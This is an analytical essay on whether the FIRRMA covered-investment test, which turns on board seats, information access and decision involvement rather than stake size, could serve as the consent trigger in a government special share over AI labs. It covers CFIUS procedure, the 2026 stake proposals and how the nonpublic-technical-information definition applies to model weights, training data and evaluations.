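# Access-Based Veto Triggers for AI Labs: The FIRRMA Covered Investment Model

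## Foreign investment review, special shares and the owners of AI labs

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is the interagency body that reviews foreign investments in American businesses for national security risks. The secretary of the Treasury chairs it, and its members include the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the US trade representative and the White House science office. President Gerald Ford created the committee by executive order in 1975, mainly to monitor foreign investment. In 1988, Congress amended the Defense Production Act to give the president the power to stop a deal.

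For the next thirty years, the review covered only deals that could give a foreigner control of an American business. Control meant the power to determine important matters affecting the company, through shares, contract or other means. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) added some investments that fall short of control. The committee can now review a foreign investment in a sensitive business, however small the stake, if it gives the investor technical information, a board position or involvement in decisions. The regulations call this a covered investment.

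That idea could also be useful outside foreign investment review. In 2026 American politicians and AI executives began to discuss public ownership of part of the AI industry. A government that wants a veto over AI companies as well as a share of their profits needs a rule for when the veto applies. FIRRMA offers a detailed example of one that does not depend on ownership percentages.

### How a CFIUS case moves

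FIRRMA made filing compulsory for certain investments, but in most cases the parties decide whether to file. Companies file voluntarily because they want certainty. The committee can review an unreported deal even after it has closed, and only a formal clearance protects against that.

Parties can file either a declaration or a full notice. The declaration is about five pages long, and the committee has 30 days to respond to it. The committee can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start a review on its own initiative, or tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion from the declaration alone, in which case they may close the deal without clearance. The full notice describes the buyer's owners, the target's business and the terms of the deal in much more detail, and it starts a review of up to 45 days. If a national security concern remains, an investigation of up to 45 days follows,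 which the committee may extend once by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide any case that gets that far. The statutory maximum is therefore 105 days, or 120 with the extension. Real cases often take longer, because lawyers usually work through a draft with the committee's staff before the review begins, and because parties who run out of time can withdraw the notice and file it again.

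The committee usually clears a deal, and it cannot then reopen the case unless the parties supplied false information or broke a condition. The conditions are set out in a mitigation agreement, a contract in which the parties promise, for example, to keep the foreign investor's staff away from certain sites or to store data only in the United States. Only the president can prohibit a deal. In March 2018 President Trump blocked Broadcom, then a Singapore company, from taking over the American chip designer Qualcomm. If a deal has already closed, the president can order the buyer to sell, as President Obama did in 2012 when he ordered the Chinese-owned company Ralls to divest its wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Such orders are rare, partly because parties tend to abandon a deal once they learn that the committee objects.

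### Special shares and what sets off the veto

CFIUS's involvement in a transaction ends with its decision unless it imposes conditions. A special share, which the press usually calls a golden share, gives a government ongoing consent rights over specified company actions. These rights don't depend on the size of the government's economic stake, so a single share with no dividend can be enough. British governments in the 1980s kept such shares in companies they privatized, including Rolls-Royce, and the US government obtained one in US Steel in 2025.

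Each act on the list is a veto trigger, an event that obliges the company to seek the special shareholder's consent. The government can use its veto only if one of these events occurs.

Suppose a government holds a special share in a fictional AI company, Tarn Labs, whose charter requires the government's consent before anyone acquires 25 percent of the votes. A foreign chip maker buys 6 percent. As part of the deal, it sends an observer to board meetings, and its engineers receive a copy of Tarn's newest model to adapt their chips to it. Tarn never asks for consent because the stake is below the threshold. A year later, the chip maker sells its shares at a profit and keeps what its engineers learned. In the same year, a domestic pension fund with no interest in the technology buys 26 percent, and the government's lawyers spend three months reviewing the purchase.

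If the charter instead required Tarn to seek consent before any investor receives nonpublic technical information or a board seat, the chip maker's deal would go to the government and the pension fund's would not. The veto has the same legal force in both versions. The second charter also has a gap, because an investor who buys 60 percent of the votes without asking for information or a board seat does not set off the trigger, and can replace the board the next day.

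### What an AI lab has to protect

Frontier developers, commonly called AI labs, are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A lab's most valuable possession is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has a copy can run the model. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive, although training it may have occupied tens of thousands of chips for months. Training methods are even easier to take, because an engineer who knows which data to use, in what order and with which corrections can remember much of it. The lab may not notice the copying, since it still has the originals, and no later order can reverse it. Ralls could comply with a presidential order by selling its wind farms, but an investor ordered out of an AI lab can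 hardly return what it has learned along with its shares.

AI labs often get investment from companies they do business with. Training and running models takes so much computing power that the labs raise capital from the firms that sell it. According to Arab48's news report *بمشاركة "سوفت بنك" و"إم جي إكس* (2026), OpenAI named Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank as the leading strategic partners in its $122 billion round of March 2026, with Microsoft continuing as an investor. Nvidia makes the chips on which most labs train their models, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing capacity. Stargate is a January 2025 plan to spend $500 billion over four years on American AI infrastructure. Its first funding came from OpenAI, SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from the United Arab Emirates that also owns shares in OpenAI.

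A supplier of this kind needs information for its work that a passive shareholder never asks for. The chip maker wants to know the architecture of the next model, and the cloud company may have the weights on its own machines. Much of this access comes from supply contracts and would continue even if the supplier sold all its shares. CFIUS can examine SoftBank and MGX because they are foreign, but it has no such authority over Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft. A special share could be drafted to cover both groups.

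### The proposals of 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pitched a government stake to the Trump administration as early as the beginning of 2025, and in April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would hold assets linked to the growth of AI. In July, the *Financial Times* reported that Altman had suggested a 5 percent stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion, according to Avcioglu's *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (2026). Under his proposal, other developers, such as Anthropic, Google and Meta, would give stakes of the same size to a shared government vehicle. It was unclear whether they would agree, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that month that Anthropic had held no such talks, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

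The plan to give the US government 5 percent of OpenAI was financial. Its stated aim was to give the public a share of AI's gains, perhaps by placing shares in savings accounts for American households, and a source told Axios in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* that the conversations were very preliminary. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, pointed out that Altman's version of public equity came without board positions. The stake would also be smaller than SoftBank's, which was about 13 percent in October. Arab48 put OpenAI's valuation in November at about $1.25 trillion, which would make a 5 percent stake worth $62.5 billion. Nobody had announced a deal by then, and Mint's *Maybe I should do it*, a late November report on Trump and Nvidia, mentioned the 5 percent stake only as an idea Altman had discussed in July.

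An economic stake may even discourage a government from using a veto. Axios observed that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a vested interest in deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Blocking the release would prevent sales that would raise the value of its shares. The holder of a special share with no dividend does not have this conflict of interest.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants the government to have voting power in AI companies as well as money from them. On 18 June 2026 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in the US Senate as bill S. 4825. His office valued the resulting fund at $7 trillion in its press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Under the Senate text, a company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data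 centers, AI computing hardware or advanced robotics would owe a tax payable in newly issued shares. After payment the government would hold 50 percent of the company's equity, with share classes in the same proportions as before. Founders often keep a special class with extra votes, and the government would get half of that class too. Later share issues, including those to employees, would incur the same tax, so the company could not dilute the government's holding.

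The president would appoint, with the Senate's consent, a seven-member commission to cast the votes. The commission would also place as many representatives on each company's board as its shares allowed, with a mandate to advance worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even where these conflict with other shareholders' financial interests. Sanders told reporters that he wanted the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

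However, the bill does not list any acts that require the commission's consent. With half of the votes, the commission could block any resolution that requires a majority, but shareholders seldom vote on whether to send weights to a cloud partner or invite an investor's engineers into a research program. The commission would depend on its directors to learn of such decisions in time and persuade the rest of the board.

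The bill would also require an AI company to separate itself from all other business, and afterward no entity engaged in any other business could hold it. Read literally, that would force out Amazon, which is both an investor and a supplier, because it sells groceries as well as computing. The text leaves open whether "held" covers a minority stake.

The bill has one sponsor and has not advanced since it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee on the day of its introduction, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026). Roll Call had judged it unlikely to pass under Republican control of Congress. Sanders was still pressing the cause on 2 December, when he called AI "a national emergency" in a Senate speech, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"*. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends in early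 January 2027. Democrats won control of the next Congress in November, so a new version may get a hearing, though it would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

The White House has repeatedly expressed interest in taking stakes in AI companies but has committed to nothing. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that on 5 June Trump said the government might take such stakes and make Americans partners in "this revolution." Hours earlier David Sacks, the president's former adviser on AI, had attacked Sanders's plan, arguing that nationalization would speed up a fusion of corporations and government. In the autumn, CoinGape reported, Trump answered "I might" when *TIME* asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. By late November he was musing about a stake in Nvidia. A February 2025 executive order had called for a plan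 for a sovereign wealth fund, but there was still no fund in June 2026, according to Columbia Gorge News.

The administration's actions elsewhere are reason to take this seriously. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted government stakes in roughly 20 companies in June and in 41 by the time CBS News published *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* around the start of December. Most are plain investments. The government paid $8.9 billion for about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel and received no board seat. US Steel is the only one of CBS's examples in which the government can veto some corporate decisions.

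It is unclear whether the president could do the same with an AI lab on his own authority. The Intel deal rested on the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes semiconductor production, and Axios expected a deal with the labs to need an act of Congress. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute complained to CBS News that the administration had built its whole portfolio without congressional approval, which suggests the lack of a specific statute may not stop the administration.

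As of December 2026, nobody had announced a government stake or a government veto in a frontier developer, and the public debate had been almost entirely about how large a share the government should hold. The size of that share determines how profits are divided, but not when a company like Tarn Labs must stop and ask for consent. To settle that, the drafters of a special share would first have to decide whether to base the trigger on what an investor owns or on the access it receives.

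## The legal test for a covered investment

The covered investment test supplements the older control test, which remains in force. The first question is whether a deal confers control. If it does, the deal falls under the older power and cannot also be a covered investment.

### Control without a majority

Under eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, a foreign investor controls a company if it has the power to decide important matters there, even if it never uses that power. This is much broader than the everyday sense of owning more than half the company. The power can come from a majority or a dominant minority of the votes, board seats, a contract, an informal understanding among shareholders, or a special share. A foreign government with a golden share in an American company could therefore control it, for CFIUS purposes, without any economic stake.

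The important matters include selling, leasing or pledging the company's principal assets; merging or dissolving it; closing or moving its factories and research facilities; major spending, new shares, debt, dividends and the operating budget; entering new lines of business; and signing or ending significant contracts. They also include the company's policies on nonpublic technical and financial information, the hiring and firing of senior managers and of employees with access to sensitive technology, and changes to the charter on any of these points. Other matters of similar weight count too. The list would make a reasonable first draft of the consent list in a special share, although CFIUS uses it to work out who runs a company and the drafters of a special share would use it to decide when the company has to ask permission.

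The rule lists several minority investor protections that do not amount to control by themselves. The investor may block a sale of substantially all the assets, a voluntary bankruptcy, contracts with the majority investors, or guarantees of those investors' debts. It may also buy new shares to maintain its percentage, block changes to the rights of its own class of stock, and block charter amendments that would undo any of these protections. The committee judges other protections case by case.

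The regulation's own examples show how little the percentage settles:

| Stake | What comes with it | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | Right to terminate the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9 percent | Vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13 percent | One of seven board seats and the listed minority protections | No |
| 20 percent | A binding promise to stay passive and two of the listed protections | No |
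| Five unrelated investors with 10 percent each | An informal arrangement to vote together | Yes, jointly |
| 2 percent of a fund, as general partner | Sole authority over the fund's decisions | Yes |
| 49 percent of a fund, as limited partner | No say in decisions | No |

If the two limited partners in the last example could veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on company boards, each would also have control.

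### What the control test missed

A foreign investor with a 13 percent stake and a board seat cannot decide anything alone, but its director attends every board meeting. Before 2018, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) could not review such a deal, however sensitive the company's work.

The act that changed this contains little explanation for the change. The findings at the front of U.S. Congress' *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* (2018) mostly cover the benefits of foreign investment, which supported 12 million American jobs, and the workload of CFIUS, which grew by 55 percent between 2011 and 2016 while its staff grew by 11 percent. A short passage adds that the nature of the riskiest investments had shifted. The reasons are easier to find in the hearings and in a Pentagon study that Mike Crapo, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee,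 said was widely credited as the catalyst for the reform. His remark is in the committee's *CFIUS Reform* (2019), the printed record of a January 2018 hearing.

Brown and Singh wrote *China's Technology Transfer Strategy* (2018) for the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, the Pentagon's office for working with technology startups. They found that Chinese investors took part in 10 to 16 percent of all venture deals from 2015 to 2017, in fields that included artificial intelligence and robotics. CFIUS could not review most of these deals because they did not give the investor control of the company. It also could not review many joint ventures or purchases of assets out of bankruptcy. In their view, export controls were little help with young companies because the control lists mostly describe products, and a startup may not have one yet.

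The 10 to 16 percent figure counts deals with a Chinese participant, so it does not measure how much of each company those investors bought or what they learned. MacroPolo (2018), a publication on the Chinese economy, praised the study's account of China's wider technology transfer system but argued that it fell far short of understanding early-stage Chinese venture investors. That criticism is a fair reason to doubt the scale of the problem, but the legal gap existed regardless of scale.

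Senator John Cornyn, who sponsored the bill with Senator Dianne Feinstein, told the January hearing that China had used minority stakes in young technology companies to get at intellectual property, trade secrets and key staff. In *Testimony of the Honorable Heath P. Tarbert Assistant Secretary of the Treasury*, Tarbert said the committee kept learning of deals that posed the same risks as the ones it was reviewing but gave the investor no control. He suspected that some parties were deliberately structuring deals to fall just short of control.

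Congress considered several ways to define the deals that CFIUS review had missed. The bill of November 2017 covered any "non-passive" investment in a critical technology company, according to the law firm Covington's *CFIUS Reform Legislation Introduced in Congress* (2017). Scott Kupor, then chair of the National Venture Capital Association, objected at the January hearing that the test for passivity was so strict that even a small corporate investor might fear failing it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* (2018) would instead have limited the new power over minority investments to investors linked to "countries of special concern."

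The final act covers investors from every country, subject to exemptions, and lists three things that bring an investment under review. Checking the terms of a deal against this list is easier for a company than proving that an investor is passive.

### Five conditions and a 4 percent stake

The implementing regulation took effect in February 2020. Under FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, a deal has to meet all of the following conditions:

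1. The investor is a foreign person and does not belong to a small exempt class, the excepted investors.
2. The investor makes an investment, directly or indirectly. The act defines that as acquiring an equity interest.
3. The target is a TID US business in which the investor does not already hold a majority. The initials stand for technology, infrastructure and data, and the business must deal in critical technology, certain critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.
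4. The deal does not give the investor control.
5. The deal affords the investor access to material nonpublic technical information, or a board seat, an observer's place or the right to nominate a director, or involvement in substantive decisions about the sensitive technology, infrastructure or data other than by voting its shares.

Any one of the rights in the fifth condition is enough. Investments in certified airlines are exempt from the whole test.

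Serra Funda, a fictional Brazilian mining company, wants better software for reading geological surveys and buys a 4 percent voting stake in Tarn Labs. The stake lets Serra Funda send an observer to board meetings and buy shares in later rounds to stay at 4 percent, but it carries no vetoes.

Serra Funda is a foreign person. If it made the purchase through a new Delaware subsidiary, the subsidiary would be one too, because a company that a foreign person controls is itself a foreign person. Serra Funda has no tie to the few allied countries whose investors are exempt. Its purchase of shares is an investment.

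The third condition is that Tarn is a TID US business. Suppose that, besides its AI models, Tarn sells a chip-design program that is a critical technology because it is on an export-control list. Tarn then meets the condition. If Tarn had nothing on such a list, no sensitive personal data and no critical infrastructure, the committee would have no power over the deal, regardless of what Serra Funda got to see.

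Serra Funda does not control Tarn, because 4 percent of the votes is not enough to decide anything and the right to maintain its percentage is one of the listed minority protections. A veto over the dismissal of Tarn's chief executive would give it control. The deal would then resemble the 9 percent example in the control rule, and the committee could review it under its older power. The fourth condition only determines which of the two powers applies, so an investor cannot avoid review by taking control.

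The observer's place satisfies the fifth condition, so the deal is a covered investment, even though the observer has no vote and Serra Funda is interested only in rocks. If Tarn withdrew the observer's place and left Serra Funda with its shares, its votes and the quarterly accounts, the deal would not be covered, because voting does not count as involvement and financial results do not count as technical information. If Tarn then invited two Serra Funda engineers to study the source code of the chip-design program as part of the deal, it would be covered again. The same access to an AI model would not be enough if the model was on no control list.

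Tarn could not avoid the rule by moving the program into a subsidiary and seating the observer only on the parent's board. A commenter raised that possibility while the Treasury was drafting the regulation. The Treasury answered with an example in which a wholly owned subsidiary holds the critical technology, and the investor's right to nominate a director at the parent is enough to make the investment covered. A special share would need a similar rule because a frontier developer can be part of a much larger company, as it is at Google.

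A charter that copied the covered investment rule word for word would require consent for Serra Funda's observer but not for a buyer who took control of the whole company. The fourth condition excludes that buyer because CFIUS deals with control under a different rule. The drafters would have to copy both rules or delete the fourth condition. If they only deleted the condition, a majority buyer who asked for neither information nor a board seat would still not need consent.

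### Rights that the investor never uses

Businesses asked the Treasury Department whether potential access to technical information would count, and from what date. In the preamble to its final rule, *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), the department answered that the committee's power begins once the investor has been "afforded" access, regardless of whether or when the investor uses it. The deal is still a covered investment even if Serra Funda's observer never attends a meeting.

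Basing the trigger on contractual rights works well for a special share. Lawyers can read those rights before anyone signs the contract, so the company can ask for consent before sharing technical information. If the trigger depended on actual use, it would operate after the investor's engineers had seen the model. Some effort will be wasted, because investors often negotiate for information they never request.

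Most researchers at an AI lab own shares in it and know its technical secrets, so a trigger that applied to any shareholder with technical access would require the government's consent for every new hire. On a natural reading, the CFIUS text avoids this problem because the investment itself must "afford" the access, and a researcher's access comes from the job. A special share that covered Americans as well as foreigners would need to keep that requirement or expressly exempt employees.

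The Treasury Department also declined to set a minimum size for covered investments. Commenters had proposed exempting deals below a certain amount or targets below a certain revenue, and Kupor had asked the Senate to exempt corporate investors with very small stakes, arguing that such investors are passive in practice. The Treasury replied that it would consider size along with the other facts of each case. Kupor's argument is reasonable for an investor that receives only shares, but the test does not cover that investor anyway. The argument is weaker for an investor that has negotiated access, and weaker still at an AI lab, where a small percentage can be a very large investment. At OpenAI's reported November valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 1 percent stake costs $12.5 billion, and a supplier that invests that much can expect OpenAI's managers to respond when it contacts them.

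Under the act, the committee can also review a change in an existing foreign investor's rights if the change could lead to control or to a covered investment. If Serra Funda bought its 4 percent in January without an observer and received one by side letter in September, the September letter would be the transaction to review. If a deal closes in stages, its completion date is the earliest date on which a share transfer or a change in rights brings it within the committee's power.

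The act counts a contingent equity interest, such as a loan that may later convert into shares, as an investment. The committee cannot review the loan alone, but it can if the loan gives the lender one of the listed rights. If the lender would gain those rights only on conversion, the committee normally waits until then, although in some circumstances it can treat the lender as having them from the start. A special share over an AI lab should have a similar rule, because otherwise investors could lend first and convert when it suited them.

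A final clause covers any other transaction or arrangement designed or intended to evade review. In 2024 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center and three other US agencies warned that some foreign companies were routing money through intermediaries or using minority and limited partner stakes to avoid CFIUS, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Warning Emerging Tech Firms About Rising Foreign Investment Risks* (2024). They also described companies that pretend to consider an investment, read the startup's files during due diligence, and never invest. A test that starts from the acquisition of equity is hard to apply to this practice. A special share could address it by requiring consent before a prospective investor sees technical information.

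### Exempt allies and fund investors

Congress told the committee to limit the new power to certain categories of foreign investor. The economist Gary Hufbauer had urged the Senate to name adversaries and focus on them. The committee instead listed a few friendly countries whose investors could be exempt, starting with Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, which share intelligence with the United States and have defense industries closely tied to its own. To stay on the list after the first two years, each country had to satisfy the committee about its own system for reviewing foreign investment.

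An investor from one of these countries must meet further conditions to qualify. Most of its ownership and at least three quarters of its board must come from excepted countries or the United States, and it must have no felony conviction in the previous five years. The committee issues no certificate, so investors judge their own status and bear the risk of being wrong. The exemption does not cover acquisitions of control, so a qualifying Canadian company can take an observer seat at Tarn without review but cannot buy the company without one.

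Some commenters wanted to exempt a further class of "trusted investors" from other countries, based on their past dealings with the committee. The Treasury Department refused, partly because the exemption removes the committee's jurisdiction altogether and so should rest on clear facts. A lab's established partners would ask the drafters of a special share for a similar exemption. The drafters could not use nationality to distinguish among American cloud companies and chip makers, and a good record is the kind of evidence the Treasury thought was not clear enough to justify an exemption. It might be safer to require everyone to seek approval and to approve familiar cases quickly.

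The venture capital industry was also worried about how the law would treat funds with foreign investors. A venture fund's general partner chooses its investments, while its limited partners supply most of the money. Kupor told the Senate that limited partners see mainly valuations and accounts, and he feared that a few foreign ones could bring every investment by an American fund under review. Congress responded with a provision now in eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds*. It lets a foreign limited partner sit on a fund's advisory board without making the fund's stake in a TID US business a covered investment. This exemption applies only if an American general partner exclusively manages the fund and the advisory board doesn't control the fund's investments or its decisions about the companies it owns. The foreign partner also may not control the fund by other means,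 such as a power to dismiss the general partner or set its pay, or receive technical information through the board.

The foreign partner must also have none of the listed rights in the target company itself. This condition means the clarification leaves only a very small gap in coverage, because any investor who gains real access through the fund loses its protection. FDD (2022), a Washington think tank, nevertheless wants the law to cover limited partner stakes that provide indirect access to critical and emerging technologies, citing Chinese state money in private equity and Silicon Valley funds. The present rule already denies protection to a partner who obtains technical information, so the change would matter mostly for looser kinds of access, such as hearing early which startups look promising.

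### Why contracts fall outside

The second condition, the equity interest, excludes more than any exemption does. A foreign company that licenses Tarn's chip-design program, or hosts Tarn's models on its servers under an ordinary commercial contract, has made no investment. The committee therefore cannot review the contract as a covered investment, even if the company sees far more of the technology than Serra Funda's observer would. Buying one share would meet the equity condition, but the investor could then argue that its access comes from the contract, not the investment. In response, the committee can require the parties to submit side agreements with their notice, and it can invoke the evasion clause if the split between shares and contract looks contrived. The investor's argument would be stronger if it had signed a genuine supply contract years before buying any shares.

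Congress deliberately left contracts out. The November 2017 bill would have let the committee review any critical technology company's contribution of intellectual property and associated support to a foreign person through "any type of arrangement," except ordinary customer relationships. This provision mainly targeted joint ventures. Cornyn said that China pressed American companies into joint ventures and then reproduced their know-how in China, and Tarbert told the Senate that some companies were moving critical technology and the expertise behind it to offshore ventures.

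IBM led the opposition at the January hearing. Its vice president Christopher Padilla, who had once run export controls at the Commerce Department, said the clause could subject a server sale to a bank in Singapore or a database license for a Swiss drug company to committee review. He predicted that the caseload would rise from about 250 a year to many thousands. The exception for ordinary customers did not reassure him, because regulators would decide later what it meant. He also thought the clause would duplicate export licensing and drive foreign customers to competitors with equally good technology. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2018) made a similar point about duplication and noted that export licensing officials already understand the technology.

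The other side also saw a role for export controls. Cornyn called them the first line of defense and the committee a second, and Tarbert said the committee could exempt transfers where export controls were adequate. James Mulvenon, who had spent twenty years studying Chinese technology for American intelligence and defense agencies, was more pessimistic. He had repeatedly failed to persuade prosecutors to take up clear export violations, and he was most troubled by American engineers in joint ventures who carried sensitive know-how in their heads.

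Senate drafters first tried to save the clause by narrowing it. Covington's *CFIUS Developments* (2018) lists exceptions in a May 2018 draft for buying goods and services from a foreign supplier, some transfers of equipment, and contributions to industry standards. Later that month, committees in both chambers approved bills without the clause, after what the legal news site JD Supra described as significant opposition from American businesses, including General Electric and IBM. Insurance Journal's *Congress Considers Tightening Oversight of Foreign Investments* (2018) reports that a lobby group for foreign companies in the United States, which had resisted the earlier drafts, dropped its objections and said Congress had removed the "overreach." CFIUS kept its older power over joint ventures that could put an American business under foreign control.

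Congress strengthened export controls in place of the clause, according to Covington's *CFIUS Update* (July 2018). The same law that contains FIRRMA requires the government to identify emerging and foundational technologies and control their export. Once the Commerce Department controls the export of such a technology, the technology automatically becomes a critical technology for CFIUS. A listing thus restricts exports and also opens minority investments in the technology's American makers to review. The arrangement depends on an up-to-date list. When the Treasury proposed its regulation in September 2019, more than a year after the act, the Commerce Department had not yet defined these technologies.

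The reasons for leaving contracts out are weaker for a special share. Padilla was worried about every American company that sells technology abroad, but a special share would bind only one lab or a few. More importantly, Congress could leave contracts out of CFIUS because export controls were supposed to cover them, and export controls generally do not stop an AI lab from giving its model weights to an American cloud company in Virginia. If the drafters kept the equity requirement and Tarn signed such a contract, it would not need government consent under either the special share or export controls. The drafters would probably have to extend the trigger to contracts that transfer weights or training methods, and then write an exception for ordinary customers that is clear enough for Tarn's sales staff to apply, a task the Senate gave up on in May 2018.

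## Access to nonpublic technical information as a trigger

An access-based trigger has to identify the information it protects, whether the access comes with shares or with a contract. The CFIUS rules call this material nonpublic technical information. The definition is in section 800.232 of the regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, and it has two clauses:

- The infrastructure clause covers what someone knows about how certain critical infrastructure is designed, where it is or how it works, if that knowledge is "not available in the public domain." It expressly includes weaknesses in physical security or cybersecurity.
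- The technology clause covers nonpublic information, including processes, techniques and methods, that is "necessary" for designing, developing, testing or making a critical technology.

Financial information about a company's performance does not count under either clause.

Only the technology clause requires that the information be necessary to make the technology. An investor who learns how a listed pipeline's control system works has received protected information, even if nobody would need it to build a pipeline. But an investor in a critical technology company can learn who uses the product, how well it works and where it fails without receiving anything needed to make it.

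### Source code and a prototype

The regulation illustrates the definition with two deals. In one, a foreign company buys 4 percent of an American business that services the control system of an interstate oil pipeline with a capacity of 600,000 barrels a day. The deal gives the buyer access to the system's nonpublic source code, so the buyer receives protected information. In the other, a foreign fund buys 5 percent of a company that is developing a critical technology. The company promises to tell the fund when it completes a demonstration prototype, but the notice will include no technical details. On these facts alone, the fund receives no protected information.

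The examples are less helpful in explaining "necessary," because neither shows information that passes the necessity test. The pipeline deal falls under the infrastructure clause, so the Treasury did not have to ask whether the buyer needed the source code to make anything.

The Treasury Department added the milestone example after commenters asked about the updates that minority investors usually receive. Commenters also asked whether the definition was limited to information needed for reverse engineering, and what "not available in the public domain" meant. The department replied that the definition may cover information needed to reverse engineer a component, and may cover other information too. Information that people with no connection to the company can readily obtain is probably in the public domain, but otherwise the answer depends on the facts of the case.

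That answer does not define "necessary." On a strict reading, information is necessary only if nobody could make the technology without it. Very little would qualify, because a competent rival can usually find another way to make the technology. On a practical reading, information is necessary if someone would need it to make this particular product. The Treasury's remark about reverse engineering supports the practical reading, since a company that reverse engineers a chip wants to copy that chip, even though it could in principle have designed a different one.

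Export control law has a similar problem. The statute defines technology as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use something, while the regulations use "required," according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The regulations limit "required" to whatever is peculiarly responsible for a product's controlled performance, but the CFIUS definition has no such limit.

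### What counts at an AI lab

Suppose for now that Tarn's newest model is a critical technology. The table shows how the practical reading of the technology clause applies to what Tarn keeps private.

| What Tarn holds | Necessary? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | Anyone with the file can produce another working model |
| Architecture | Yes, the unpublished parts | Nobody can run the weights or continue training them without it |
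| Training recipe | Yes | It is a method of developing the model |
| Training data | Yes, the selected and cleaned set | The original web pages are public but Tarn's selection is not |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Together yes, singly doubtful | The model learned from thousands of them and would hardly miss one |
| Unpublished evaluation results | Usually no | A test score is close to a milestone notice |
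| Security arrangements | No | Nobody needs them to build the model |
| Compute plans | Mostly no | Chip numbers and dates are not a method, but instructions for dividing the training among the chips are |

The weights are an odd case because the clause protects information needed to make a technology, and weights are arguably the technology itself. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, quotes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein taking that view. The difference matters for most products, because an investor who receives one advanced chip still cannot manufacture a second. But copying a model takes only the weights file, so the weights also contain everything needed to produce it.

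Reinforcement-learning environments are practice tasks that a computer can score automatically, such as a broken program for the model to repair. If Serra Funda asked for ten of Tarn's environments every month, no single batch would be necessary to develop the model, but after some years Serra Funda would have most of the collection. The definition has no explicit rule for adding up small disclosures. The CFIUS rules on personal data do add up, counting people across all the listed categories together. The terms of a special share could treat repeated disclosures to the same investor as a single disclosure.

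Evaluation results can be sensitive without being necessary. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to public reports summarized by Mayer Brown, an American company had told officials that researchers knew how to bypass the models' safety guardrails. The bypass exposed the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Nobody needs to know the bypass to design or produce the models. A lawyer could argue that it is necessary to "test" them, but testing usually means checking that a product works, and a lab can do that without knowing the bypass.

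Security arrangements fall outside the technology clause even more clearly. An investor who knew which employees could copy Tarn's weights, and how Tarn monitored them, could use that knowledge to plan a theft but not to build a model. The infrastructure clause would cover this knowledge if AI labs were on the committee's infrastructure list, because it covers "vulnerability information" and has no necessity test. The drafters of a special share could borrow that clause's wording and apply it to the places where a lab stores and trains its models.

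A broader definition would also catch more harmless disclosures. Tarn's insurers need to know something about its security, and its chip suppliers need to know how many chips it will want next year. If the special share required consent for every such disclosure, the government would spend much of its time on routine approvals. It could exempt disclosures that a supplier needs for a specific job and may not use for anything else, but suppliers also learn the most from those disclosures.

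### Interfaces, encrypted weights and early copies

Most people use an AI model by sending it questions over the internet while the weights stay on the lab's servers. If Serra Funda's geologists use Tarn's model this way, on the same terms as any other customer, they receive no protected information, because they never see the weights or the code, and people with no connection to Tarn can get the same answers.

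The Commerce Department took a different view of interfaces in June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the department's letter treated remote use as a "release" of the model and required Anthropic to obtain a license before giving the two models to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. Mayer Brown pointed out that the department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

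The best argument for the department's position is distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The essay in the Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison from the export rules. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. An expert can laboriously work back from object code to something like the source, yet giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States does not count as an export. If sharing object code does not count as releasing the source code, the authors see little reason to treat a chat with a model as a release of the model.

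For an investment trigger, the terms of access matter more than whether an interface exists. Suppose Tarn lets Serra Funda ask unlimited questions of a version of its model without safety filters, see the probability the model assigned to each word, and train its own models on the answers. Few ordinary customers get that access. Even so, the answers may fail the necessity test, because they make it easier to build a similar model but aren't needed to develop Tarn's. A special share meant to stop distillation would therefore have to name these privileges separately.

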